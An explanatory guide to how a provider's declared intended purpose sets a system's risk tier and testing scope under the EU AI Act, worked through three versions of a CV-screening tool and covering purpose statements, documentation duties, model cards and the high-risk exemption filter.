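# How a system's declared intended use shapes AI risk classification and the scope of testing

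## What intended purpose means and who declares it

The intended purpose of an AI system is the use its maker offers it for, as described in the maker's own documents. Under the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems sold or used in the EU, this description largely determines a system's risk tier, and the tier determines which duties apply, including testing. US medical-device law has a similar concept called intended use. "Declared purpose" can serve as a general term for what the responsible party says a system is for under any of these laws.

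Suppose a company trains one model to read job applications and sells it in three versions. Version A copies facts from each CV (degrees, employers, dates) into a table that recruiters can search. Version B writes a short summary of each applicant for a recruiter. Version C scores the applicants against the job description and ranks them. The versions differ only in the instructions given to the model, the screen the recruiter sees and the sales brochure.

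The legal position may well differ too. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives worked examples for hiring and workplace tools, treats a system that organises CV information in a searchable database, as version A does, as exempt from the high-risk tier because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores and rankings is high-risk, even though recruiters can override it. The seller of version C therefore faces mandatory testing, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment (a formal demonstration that the system meets the requirements).

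Version B has no example of its own, and its position is uncertain. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a task is merely preparatory if its output is general background for the person deciding, but not if the output is a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case. A summary that restates a CV in fewer words might pass, but one that calls the applicant "strong technically, thin on management" is an evaluation. Even the plain restatement involves choosing what to leave out, and the draft counts sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" as a value judgement. Version B's classification therefore depends heavily on what the company says its summaries are supposed to contain.

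The Commission published these guidelines on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, gives 23 July as the end of the consultation and the end of 2026 as the promised date for adoption. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

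### The definition in pieces

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends for it, including "the specific context and conditions of use" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The provider is, roughly, whoever sells the system under its own name. The provider declares the intended purpose in the instructions for use, the promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation.

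*Use* means what somebody does with the output, so "ranks applicants for interview" describes a use, while "reads CVs" describes only a function. The European Commission asks providers to describe the functions so that their scope is unambiguous, and to describe each setting if the system is intended for several. One sensitive use is enough to affect a system's risk classification, even if its other uses are harmless. For example, a credit tool that assesses both companies and private individuals is still high-risk if most of its customers only assess companies.

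*Context* covers who uses the system, on whom and at what point in a decision. The Commission's employment examples show that it can change a system's classification. Software that an employment agency uses to match CVs to vacancies is in the high-risk hiring category, whether it ranks candidates for employers or suggests job postings to jobseekers. Software that a jobseeker runs privately to rank the same vacancies against their own CV is not, even though the computation could be identical. The agency's tool affects who gets referred and which jobs people see, whereas the jobseeker's tool gives advice to one person who asked for it.

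*Conditions* are the limits within which the provider offers the system. They cover the languages it handles, the kinds of job, the form of the input, and what has to happen before anyone acts on the output. Some conditions affect the system's legal classification. The Commission exempts a tool that audits past hiring decisions for bias, partly because the data are anonymised and the tool has no part in live recruitment. But the Commission states in its draft that a provider cannot turn a high-risk system into a low-risk one simply by requiring a human to be involved.

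The provider's documents determine the intended purpose, so nobody has to establish what its staff privately had in mind. The brochure counts alongside the manual. Instructions for use inform the customer, while the technical documentation is largely for regulators and assessors, so a company can describe its product modestly to one audience and generously to another. The Commission reads all the materials together, so terms of service that exclude hiring will not help a provider whose demonstrations show the product shortlisting candidates.

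In that passage the Commission also lists contracts, terms of service and usage policies among the materials to consider. The statutory definition mentions none of these. It would be odd to ignore them, and they may count as instructions or statements, but no court has yet ruled that they do.

The assessment happens before the system goes on the market or into service, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the system for the listed purpose. A company that markets version C has a system intended for ranking applicants, even if every customer so far has switched the ranking off.

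Point 13 defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but that a provider could expect, given how people tend to behave and how the system may interact with other software, AI or not. With version A, a recruiter might sort the table by year of graduation and stop reading at a certain age. With version B, a recruiter might paste forty summaries into a general chatbot and ask for the best five. The seller described neither use, but both are easy to predict. The boundary between misuse and intended purpose is not always clear, though, because under the draft guidelines a provider who presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistent limits, will be taken to intend the high-risk uses as well, particularly those that are feasible and foreseeable.

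Point 18 defines the *performance* of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Legally, then, the job-application model's performance can only be judged against a particular intended purpose. An evaluator (anyone who tests or audits a system) would check whether version A copies dates and employers correctly. For version C, the evaluator would check whether the ranking follows suitability for the job and whether it treats groups of applicants differently, and excellent results for version A would be very little evidence on either question.

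### Who may declare it

The intended purpose is declared by the *provider*, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The company selling versions A to C is the provider even if a contractor wrote all the code. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that it is uncertain how much control or involvement makes a firm the provider when it outsources development. A staffing firm that commissions a ranking tool to its own specification and sells it under its own brand looks like a clear case, but a firm that asks a vendor for two small changes to a standard product does not.

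A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. This includes the employer who buys version B, but not the jobseeker polishing a CV at home. Deployers receive the declared purpose with the instructions for use, but a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical in which Microsoft's policy forbids using its Copilot assistant to screen CVs, but a company's staff do so anyway. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls the rule potentially a "massive time bomb" because firms might become providers without realising it.

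The term *operator* causes more confusion than either of these. In the AI Act, it covers the provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. Being an operator does not by itself give a party the right to declare a system's intended purpose. An importer or distributor passes on a system whose purpose the provider has already set.

AI developers commonly use the same word differently, to mean a business that takes another company's model, writes standing instructions for it, connects its own data and offers the result to users. That business's legal role depends on what it does.

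- If a recruitment agency builds a screening assistant on a bought-in model and sells it under its own name, the agency is the provider of that assistant and declares its purpose. Since it integrates a model into a system, the Act's term for it is "downstream provider".
- If it builds the assistant for its own recruiters only, it is probably provider and deployer at once, because "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use.
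- If it merely adjusts the settings of a finished product that still carries the vendor's name, it is normally a deployer, and the vendor's declaration stands.

The provider writes the declaration and makes the first assessment of what follows from it, but national market surveillance authorities, the regulators who police products already on sale, supervise that assessment.

### Why the law looks at purpose

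Before AI regulation, European product-safety law already required products to be safe for the use their maker describes and for the misuse a sensible maker would expect. The EU's 2006 machinery directive included both ideas. Its 2017 medical devices regulation ties a device's intended purpose to the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the clinical evaluation. The Commission used nearly the same definition in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and the text in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I* has the same definition of intended purpose as the law today. Much of the Act's related vocabulary also comes from product law, including CE marking, conformity assessment and notified bodies (the outside organisations that carry out some assessments).

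Tying the duties to purpose matches the burden to the possible harm, which for version C is that a person loses a job opportunity for bad reasons. If legislators regulated the technique instead, they would have to apply the same rules to the job-application model whatever it was used for. Either the company would need a full conformity assessment to copy dates into a table, or it could rank applicants with no assessment at all.

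The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has been in force since 2 December 2026. The legislators made clear that they did not want to stop providers developing the technical ability to generate images. They also left room for clothing try-on and for medical uses such as anatomical simulation, which can involve generating the same kind of realistic body as the banned use.

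But where the harm is grave enough, EU legislators seem to back up the declared purpose with a test of what the system can do. A provider breaks the ban if producing such images is the system's intended purpose, or if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The rule for safety components, the parts of a product that protect people or property, is similar. Whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever the provider says.

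The obvious weakness is that the party who writes the declaration also bears the compliance costs of a strict classification. The concept also suits an X-ray machine, which has few plausible uses, better than a language model, which has thousands. The EU partly concedes this. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, the EU regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

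### The tiers and their dates

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the Act's four tiers. The top tier is prohibited practices, nine by the Commission's count, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second is high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, and Annex I lists product laws, so AI in a medical device, for instance, can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The third tier is systems with transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images as artificial, and the fourth is everything else, which the Act leaves largely unregulated. The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and most of the remaining rules since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules for the listed uses were also due to start on that August date, but the European Parliament and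 Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, citing delays with technical standards and national authorities. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

So as of December 2026, not even version C of the company's job-application model carries high-risk duties yet. If version C is lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for use by public authorities, in which case the company and its customers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

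## How to write a statement of intended purpose

The company selling version B, the CV summariser, might describe it like this:

> Our AI gives hiring teams clear, insightful summaries of every candidate, so they can find the best people faster.

That description is nearly useless for classifying or testing the tool, though it may do for a brochure. "Insightful" suggests that the tool evaluates applicants, and "find the best people" suggests that it helps to select them. A reader can't tell from it whether the tool can handle a CV in Polish. The wording also matters legally, because the brochure counts towards the intended purpose.

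The AI Act has no template for a statement of intended purpose. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), a paper on assessing effects on fundamental rights, notes that the Act's definition of intended purpose leaves open what information to include. The paper uses three headings, which are purpose, capability and domain. These are too few for version B, because its classification depends on what recruiters do with the summaries. The definition, the Act's documentation rules and the Commission's draft guidelines together suggest nine elements: function, inputs and outputs, users, people affected, setting, the output's role in a decision, human oversight, conditions of use and exclusions.

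### The nine elements

The *function* is what the tool does, preferably described with a verb that somebody could check. "Supports screening" is too vague. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) divides AI-assisted screening into five stages: extracting information from CVs, converting it into numerical form, scoring applicants, shortlisting them, and making the final decision, which stays with a person. A tool that "supports screening" could be extracting information, which is probably exempt from the high-risk tier, or shortlisting applicants, which is not.

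The statement then lists the tool's *inputs and outputs*. If the company doesn't specify the inputs, customers may add interview notes or social media profiles, and the tool will summarise material it hasn't been tested on. The outputs matter even more for version B. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes between describing an application, for example by sorting degrees into standard categories, and producing competence profiles that affect shortlisting. A word limit makes a summary more like a competence profile, because the model can't fit fifteen jobs into 100 words and has to select the most important ones. A fixed list of fields, each given in full, removes most of that choice.

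The *users* are the people who will read the output. "Hiring teams" could include recruiters, line managers and an outside agency. A trained recruiter knows that the summary leaves out the cover letter, but a manager who opens it just before an interview may not. The company needs to know who its users are to decide what the instructions have to explain.

The *people affected* are the applicants. If the company leaves them out of the statement, its testers will probably use whatever CVs are to hand, perhaps tidy ones from recent graduates, and never discover how the tool handles a career break or a foreign degree. Relabelling the applicants has little legal effect, though. Calling them "contractors" would not take the tool out of the hiring category, because the Commission includes the selection of self-employed people in it.

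The *setting* covers the kind of job and the stage of the process. Under the Commission's draft, recruitment runs from the search for potential applicants until any contract is signed. A tool that answers new employees' questions after that is outside the hiring category, but it may fall into a separate category for managing workers if it feeds into performance evaluations. If the statement doesn't specify a setting, a customer could reasonably assume that version B suits all of these uses.

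The *output's role in a decision* is probably the most important element for version B. According to the draft, whether a task is merely preparatory depends on its role in the decision-making process and how close it comes to the final human decision. The Commission gives the example of a system that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, which could count as preparatory because it doesn't analyse the individual case. A CV summary does concern an individual case, so the company has more to explain. If it says nothing, a regulator will have only the phrase "find the best people" to judge by.

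A description of *human oversight* should specify who does the checking, when they do it and what material they check, rather than just state that "a human stays in the loop". The Commission accepts that human involvement can help to show that a task is preparatory, though it is not enough by itself. For example, a rule that recruiters must open the CV before deciding could help, particularly if the software enforces it.

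*Conditions of use* include languages, file types and document length. If the statement omits them, an accuracy figure measured on typed English CVs will appear to cover scanned Polish ones too. Punzi and colleagues describe how firms that integrate another company's model struggle to get the technical information they need to demonstrate compliance. A company without that information would have to base its conditions of use on its own tests.

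Exclusions should name the uses that customers are likely to try. A recital to the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, links the instructions for use to educating deployers about "intended and precluded uses". But an exclusion has to fit the product. "Not for use in recruitment" would make no sense on a CV summariser, and the Commission gives exclusions little weight when the provider's other materials contradict them.

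### Version B rewritten

A precise statement for version B might read:

> The tool turns one CV at a time into a short text that gives only every job with its employer and dates, every qualification and every language listed in the CV. The text contains no opinion, score or prediction about the applicant, and no comparison with the vacancy or other applicants. Recruiters who are employed by the hiring company and have completed our training use the tool on people who have applied for an advertised office job at that company. They use the text to find their way around the CV, and the software does not accept a decision until they have opened the CV itself. The tool accepts typed CVs of up to six pages in English or German and rejects anything else with an error message. Customers must not sort or filter applicants by the text, assess current employees with it, or pass it to another system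 that scores, ranks or selects people.

The revised statement replaces "insightful summaries" with a list of fields, so the model no longer selects what is interesting about someone. "Hiring teams" has become trained recruiters at the hiring company, which excludes line managers and agencies. "Every candidate" has become people who have applied for an advertised office job, which rules out searching a database for people who never applied. "Find the best people faster" has been replaced with the more modest role of helping recruiters navigate a document they still have to open.

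The remaining sentences add information that isn't in the brochure. The rule about opening the CV provides oversight, the paragraph on languages and length sets the conditions, and the last paragraph lists the exclusions. The brochure must also change, perhaps to "Every job, date and qualification in one short text".

The rewriting has also changed the product. Version B is now close to version A written in full sentences, and the sales team may well object that customers wanted highlights. If the company wants to sell highlights, it should say so in the statement and plan for the high-risk tier. Even the modest version is not guaranteed an exemption, because the Commission's draft says only that tools presenting facts without evaluative weight "may fall outside scope". Its example is software that displays an unaltered employment history, which is not quite the same as generating text.

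### Whether an outsider could apply it

A statement is testable if somebody who had no part in writing it can take a particular use and say whether it falls inside. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends more precise, testable reporting of intended purpose for much the same reason. A cheap way to check is to give the statement and a list of possible uses to two colleagues from another department, and ask each of them to mark every use as inside, outside or unclear. For version B, the results might look like this:

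| Use | Verdict | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reads the text, then the CV, and invites the applicant | Inside | "open the CV itself before recording a decision" |
| A recruiter pastes forty texts into a chatbot and asks for the best five | Outside | "pass it to another system that scores, ranks or selects people" |
| A line manager reads the text before an interview | Outside | "Recruiters employed by the hiring company" |
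| A recruiter uploads a CV in Polish | Outside | "English or German" |
| A current employee applies for an advertised job in another department | Unclear | "people who have applied", but also "current employees" |

The last row shows a drafting mistake. The company presumably wanted to prevent managers from using the tool in appraisals, and changing the wording to "current employees who have not applied for the job" would fix the mistake. The wording is clear about the line manager, but it may be commercially unrealistic. If most customers let managers read the texts, the company should list managers as users, write instructions for them and test with them.

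Claims about the output also need to be testable. "No opinion" is testable if an outsider can compare fifty texts with the CVs they are based on and mark every statement that has no source in the CV. "Unbiased" and "objective" are too vague for this test because neither term specifies what to mark.

A user can follow the statement's wording and still defeat its aim. A recruiter who opens each CV for one second has complied with the statement, and the software will accept the decision. Better wording cannot prevent this, but the company could check its logs to see how often it happens.

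### What the AI Act requires on paper

If version B is high-risk, the company will need two documents once the duties apply. The first is the instructions for use, whose minimum contents appear on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The intended purpose is one item on the list, and several other items depend on it:

- the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that customers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
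- known or foreseeable circumstances in which the intended use, or reasonably foreseeable misuse, could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, performance for the specific groups of people on whom customers will use the system
- where appropriate, specifications for the input data
- where applicable, information that helps deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately

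The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures, the hardware and maintenance the system needs and, where relevant, how deployers can collect and read its logs. All this information must be concise, complete, correct and comprehensible to the deployer.

The second document is the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page begins the list of contents with the intended purpose, the provider's name and the version of the system. The provider must also explain how the system interacts with other software, what its developers designed it to optimise for, what they assumed about the people it will be used on and what output they expect. The documentation must include dated and signed test reports, the expected accuracy in relation to the intended purpose, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit this particular system. An evaluator can use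 that explanation to identify an unsuitable metric, such as when a company reports how fluent its summaries are but customers need to know whether the dates are right.

*Article 11*, on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Smaller firms can supply the same elements in simplified form, using a template that the Commission must produce.

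Neither list has a separate item for the output's role in a decision or for exclusions, though the item on interpreting the output comes closest. A company could complete every item and still omit the fact that version B's classification depends on. It is safer to include the output's role and the exclusions in the statement of intended purpose itself, and to use the same wording in both documents.

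If the company concludes that version B is exempt, it doesn't need either document under these rules, but it must record its reasoning before release. In its draft, the European Commission lists four parts for this assessment: the intended purpose, why the system falls under a listed use, which exemption applies and why, and why the system doesn't perform profiling. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

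Providers should be careful when naming the exemption. On its page of employment examples, the European Commission describes the tool that organises CV information as performing a narrow procedural task, which is point (a) of Article 6(3), but cites point (d), which covers preparatory tasks. Under the draft, both can apply to the same task, but a provider should still work out which one it is relying on rather than copy the citation.

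### Model cards and the NIST framework

Developers were already writing down intended uses before the Act. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a short standard document to accompany a trained model. Its "intended use" section lists the primary intended uses, the primary intended users, and out-of-scope uses. Their sample card for a smile detector recommends uses such as adding cartoon smiles to photographs, and warns against using it to detect emotions.

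A model card covers function, users and exclusions fairly well, but its intended-use section has no entry for the output's role in a decision or for human oversight. The card also describes only the model, which versions A, B and C share. It could therefore be accurate and complete without helping anyone classify version B.

Model cards are now routine on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, where the standard template has fields for direct, downstream and out-of-scope use. The large AI companies publish longer documents, often called system cards, which mostly report capability and safety tests. *TechOps* (2025), a set of documentation templates for the AI Act, also records intended use, but has separate templates for the model and the application. The model template covers intended uses, known uses with their risk levels under the Act, and unsuitable applications. Developers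 can complete it without knowing every system that will later include the model. Whoever builds such a system fills in the application template and ideally adds the new use to the model's list.

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a broader approach. Under "map", one of the framework's four functions, an organisation documents the system's intended purposes, the settings where it expects people to use the system, the users and their expectations, the relevant laws and norms, the possible benefits and harms, and its own assumptions. It also defines the system's tasks and the limits of its knowledge, and describes how people will use and oversee the output. This covers nearly all nine elements, including the system's role in a decision, which the Act's lists leave out.

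NIST also expects the mapping to inform an early decision on whether to build or deploy the system. A provider who starts writing the intended purpose a week before launch has missed that stage. Mapping doesn't put a system in a legal tier, and the framework carries no penalties of its own. Organisations use it mainly to structure their internal risk management, and both buyers and developers can use it. For example, an employer considering version B could map its own hiring process, notice that its line managers do most of the reading, and raise this with the vendor before signing.

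### What happened when practitioners tried to classify their systems

There is some evidence that a clear purpose makes classification easier. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (*Self-Service or Not?*, 2025) built a web tool that leads users through the Act's risk categories with a series of questions. Two legal experts checked its logic. All three authors work at Siemens, and the study's participants worked at an industrial company with more than 100,000 employees.

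In the first round, 11 practitioners each classified one of their own real AI projects, such as a system that detects brawls from cameras on trains, while at least two researchers watched. Participants answered more confidently when their system had a clear purpose, functionality and context of use, and often struggled when it was broad or unfinished. The researchers concluded that a classification tool should ask about inputs, outputs, intended purpose, users and human oversight before it asks the legal questions. These earlier questions cover much of the list of nine elements.

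The finding is plausible, but it comes from observing 11 people. The researchers didn't give separate groups vague and precise statements for the same system, so the clearly described projects may simply have been easier to classify. They also write that such prompts improve accuracy, but they mostly measured confidence and behaviour, and they report no rate of correct classifications. Of the ten participants who answered a follow-up survey, only half agreed that they felt confident using the tool on their own.

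In the second round, 67 people used a revised tool without observers, while the software logged their clicks. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those named the question about whether other EU product laws cover the system and require an outside assessment. A better statement of purpose would only partly help users answer that question, since they also have to know those laws. Definitions and worked examples were the most popular forms of help. Only about 9% clicked to get an expert's contact details, although participants rated having an expert available very highly in the questionnaire.

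In the sessions Schnitzer and colleagues observed, several participants answered questions about prohibited practices by thinking about how someone could misuse their system instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong category. The researchers attribute this to the legal wording, which in that part of the Act focuses on actions and outcomes. Someone classifying version B could easily make the same mistake, reasoning that it must be a ranking tool because a recruiter could paste its summaries into a chatbot and ask for a ranking. The company should record that possibility as foreseeable misuse, on a separate line from the intended purpose.

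## How intended purpose sets the risk tier under the EU AI Act

Once the provider has written the statement of intended purpose, it can classify the system by answering a series of legal questions in order. If a system falls under a prohibition, nobody may sell it, so its risk tier is irrelevant. If it is high-risk because of the product it belongs to, the provider can't use the exemption available for the sensitive uses in Annex III.

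Before software can be assigned a risk tier, it must count as an AI system and fall within the Act's scope. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations. All three versions of the job-application tool run on a trained model, so they qualify. A web form that copies typed answers into a spreadsheet probably would not. Purpose helps determine whether a system is within scope. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

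### Prohibited practices

Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, and the role of purpose varies among them. Several of the bans on supplying a system refer to a "specific purpose", including those on scraping facial images to build recognition databases and on inferring emotions at work. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people are wider, covering systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting someone's behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A harmless declared purpose is therefore no defence under these bans. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places applies only to the use of such systems, not to their sale. The new ban on intimate images, described earlier, combines intended purpose with a test of what the system foreseeably produces.

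None of the three versions comes close to these practices. But if the company added video interviews and inferred from applicants' faces whether they were nervous, that would probably fall under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. According to the European Commission, no safeguard makes a prohibited employment tool lawful. Most systems that fall under an exception to a prohibition are high-risk.

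### Products and safety components

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be intended as a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. Medical software is often classified as high-risk under this rule.

In a lift, a system that detects whether somebody is standing in the doorway is a safety component because it is meant to prevent injuries. A system that predicts which floor the lift should wait at is meant for convenience. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a rule that systems used solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience and similar non-safety functions are not safety components. The provider of the waiting-floor system could rely on that rule unless a malfunction would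 endanger people. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that merely operating inside a regulated product doesn't give a system a safety function.

The amendment also narrows the second condition. An outside assessment doesn't count if the product needs it only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The European Commission published its draft guidance on products in May, before these changes, so providers should check it against the amended text.

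The job-application tool isn't part of any such product, so the company moves on to Annex III.

### The listed uses

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. To be high-risk under Annex III, a system's intended purpose must include one of the specific uses listed under these areas; working in the area is not enough. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can change it through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

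In employment, the first entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. The European Commission interprets this broadly. A tool that only analyses applications is covered if its analysis affects who reaches the next stage, because that works as a filter. Evaluation includes qualitative judgements, which need only appreciably influence the decision. But the entry doesn't cover a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements, since it doesn't recruit or select anyone. Nor does it cover one that tracks a company's reputation as an employer.

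WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly. The recruitment examples support this conclusion, since they include a platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for consumers, which few people would call a recruitment tool.

Two entries in Annex III lack the phrase "intended to be used", but this seems to make little difference. The entry on systems for handling emergency calls and dispatching help uses slightly different wording that still refers to what the system is intended to do. The other entry lists remote biometric identification systems by name, and the Act defines these as systems whose purpose is to identify people who take no active part in the process, usually from a distance. The Commission gives the example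 of a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo, which is verification and therefore excluded from the entry. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes remote biometric identification.

Adding a human reviewer makes no difference at this step, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A version C whose rankings a recruiter must approve is still intended for ranking applicants. Human oversight is also one of the duties of the high-risk tier, so it would be strange if a provider could leave the tier by supplying it. In one of the Commission's examples, a background-check tool labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. The tool is classified as high-risk even though a human review is formally part of the process, because in practice the labels heavily influence who advances.

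The provider also has to classify the system before anyone uses it, because a high-risk system must already comply when it goes on the market or into service. The company can't release version B as exempt and decide on its classification after seeing how recruiters use it. It can develop and test the tool internally first, because the Act excludes such work, but the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A trial on a customer's live applicants would therefore need separate legal attention.

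### The four conditions of the filter

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk tier under Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls the filter. The filter is meant for tools that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision, meaning they don't affect its substance. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions, but the Commission interprets all of them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The filter doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk under the product route.

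*A narrow procedural task* changes the format, structure or presentation of information. For example, a school could use a system to sort applications by the grade each child is applying for. The Commission also describes a visa tool that scans files, puts documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The tool would lose the exemption if it hid documents, ranked them by value or suggested next steps. In recruitment, scheduling interviews qualifies. Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register also qualifies, even though a "not confirmed" result could end an application, because the output is a plain fact and staff follow up any problems.

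To count as *improving the result of a previously completed human activity*, a system must only refine work that a person has already finished. A tool that corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished interview report would probably qualify, but one that reads the report and proposes a different candidate would not, because the improvement must not change the position of the people affected.

*Detecting decision-making patterns* allows the software a more substantial role, in which it may compare a completed human assessment with earlier ones and point out a discrepancy. The tool must work only after the assessment is complete and must not propose a new one. A person may then change the original decision, but only through a proper review. The Commission's example is a system that analyses past eligibility checks by benefits officials without proposing outcomes for live cases.

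*A preparatory task* comes before the assessment, and its possible impact on that assessment must be very low. Standard examples are indexing, searching, processing and linking files. It differs from a narrow procedural task mainly in timing, because a narrow procedural task can also take place during the assessment.

Here the human reviewer can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but adding a reviewer to a scoring tool does not change what the tool does.

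A small difference in intended purpose can change a system's risk tier, as with software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the software only writes the text, the Commission treats this as a narrow procedural task, so the software is not high-risk. If the software decides which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job and software that bases them on past hiring may repeat old discrimination.

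### Profiling

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even when it meets one of the four conditions. Any AI system processes data automatically, and a recruitment tool nearly always handles personal data, so disputes are usually about whether the tool evaluates aspects of a person.

The European Commission says that an evaluation must include some form of prediction, assessment or judgement. Grouping people to predict how well they can do a job counts as an evaluation, but sorting them by age or height doesn't necessarily count.

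A system can lose the exemption by profiling people other than job applicants. In one example, an employer uses a system to find deviations from its past hiring patterns, which could meet the condition on detecting patterns. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, which is profiling, so the exemption doesn't apply. A provider who checks only how its tool treats applicants would miss this profiling.

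### Linked components

If a company divided a ranking tool into modules that each perform a harmless task to avoid the high-risk tier, the European Commission would judge the modules together. Components count as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and an exemption for any single module then no longer applies. The same goes for AI agents that coordinate in pursuit of a high-risk purpose.

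Suppose the company sells version A together with version C, and C ranks applicants using the table that A produces. Version A on its own would probably be exempt, but the whole package is high-risk, including A, the part that copies dates. The company could keep the exemption for A if A were separable from the ranking and didn't feed it. Selling the two under different names would not be enough.

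The position is less clear if a customer connects version A to another vendor's ranking tool. If the company's documents forbid this, as they might, the company has hardly declared the combined purpose. The Commission doesn't say in its passage on linked components who the provider of such a combination would be. The customer may become the provider by changing the purpose, under rules discussed later.

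### Recording and registering an exemption

The provider decides for itself whether the filter applies. It must record its reasoning, show the assessment to the authorities on request, and register the exempt system in an EU database. In their July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty, reasoning that public accountability still depends on it, but reduced the information required. The European Commission encourages customers to look up a claimed exemption in the database before buying.

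Under this rule, providers have to register systems that the filter exempts, but not systems whose use falls outside Annex III. For example, the provider of a tool that organises CVs has to register it because that use is listed, even though the filter exempts the tool. A tool that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording doesn't need to be registered under this rule because its use isn't listed.

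Market surveillance authorities can re-examine a classification and require the provider to make the system comply with the high-risk rules. If they find that the provider misclassified it to avoid those rules, they can impose penalties. An exemption does not affect other laws, such as data protection law, which still applies to CVs.

### Versions A, B and C

Version C is the easiest to classify. It ranks applicants, which is a listed use, and scoring people on their suitability for a job is profiling, so none of the four conditions can exempt it from the high-risk tier. Replacing the scores with an ordered list would not change this, since the European Commission counts prioritising certain applicants as evaluation. Using labels such as "high fit" and "low fit" instead of scores would not change it either.

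Version A analyses job applications, which is a listed use, but it is probably exempt, like the searchable CV database in the Commission's examples. The company should document its reasoning and register the tool.

Version A's search box could still make it high-risk. The Commission classifies a sourcing tool as high-risk when it searches CV databases for profiles matching a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and generates a shortlist. A recruiter who searches version A's table for "Java, five years" also gets a short list of people. The difference may be that version A returns every record containing the search term, while the sourcing tool evaluates which profiles match. If the company upgraded to a search that also finds related terms and puts the "most relevant" applicants at the top, that difference would largely disappear, and version A might lose its exemption.

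Version B is harder, because the answer depends on individual sentences in its summaries. Here is how five lines about an invented applicant might fare under the draft:

| Line in the summary | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "2019–2023: site manager, Hansen Bau" | Supports an exemption | Restates the employment history |
| "Eleven years in construction" | Probably harmless | Adds up dates, but the software has to decide which jobs count |
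| "No job listed for 2017–2018" | Contestable | True, but the high-risk background-check tool also flags employment gaps |
| "Has the experience this vacancy requires" | Points to high-risk | Compares the applicant with the job |
| "Confident leader" | Points to high-risk | Judges the applicant, which is probably profiling too |

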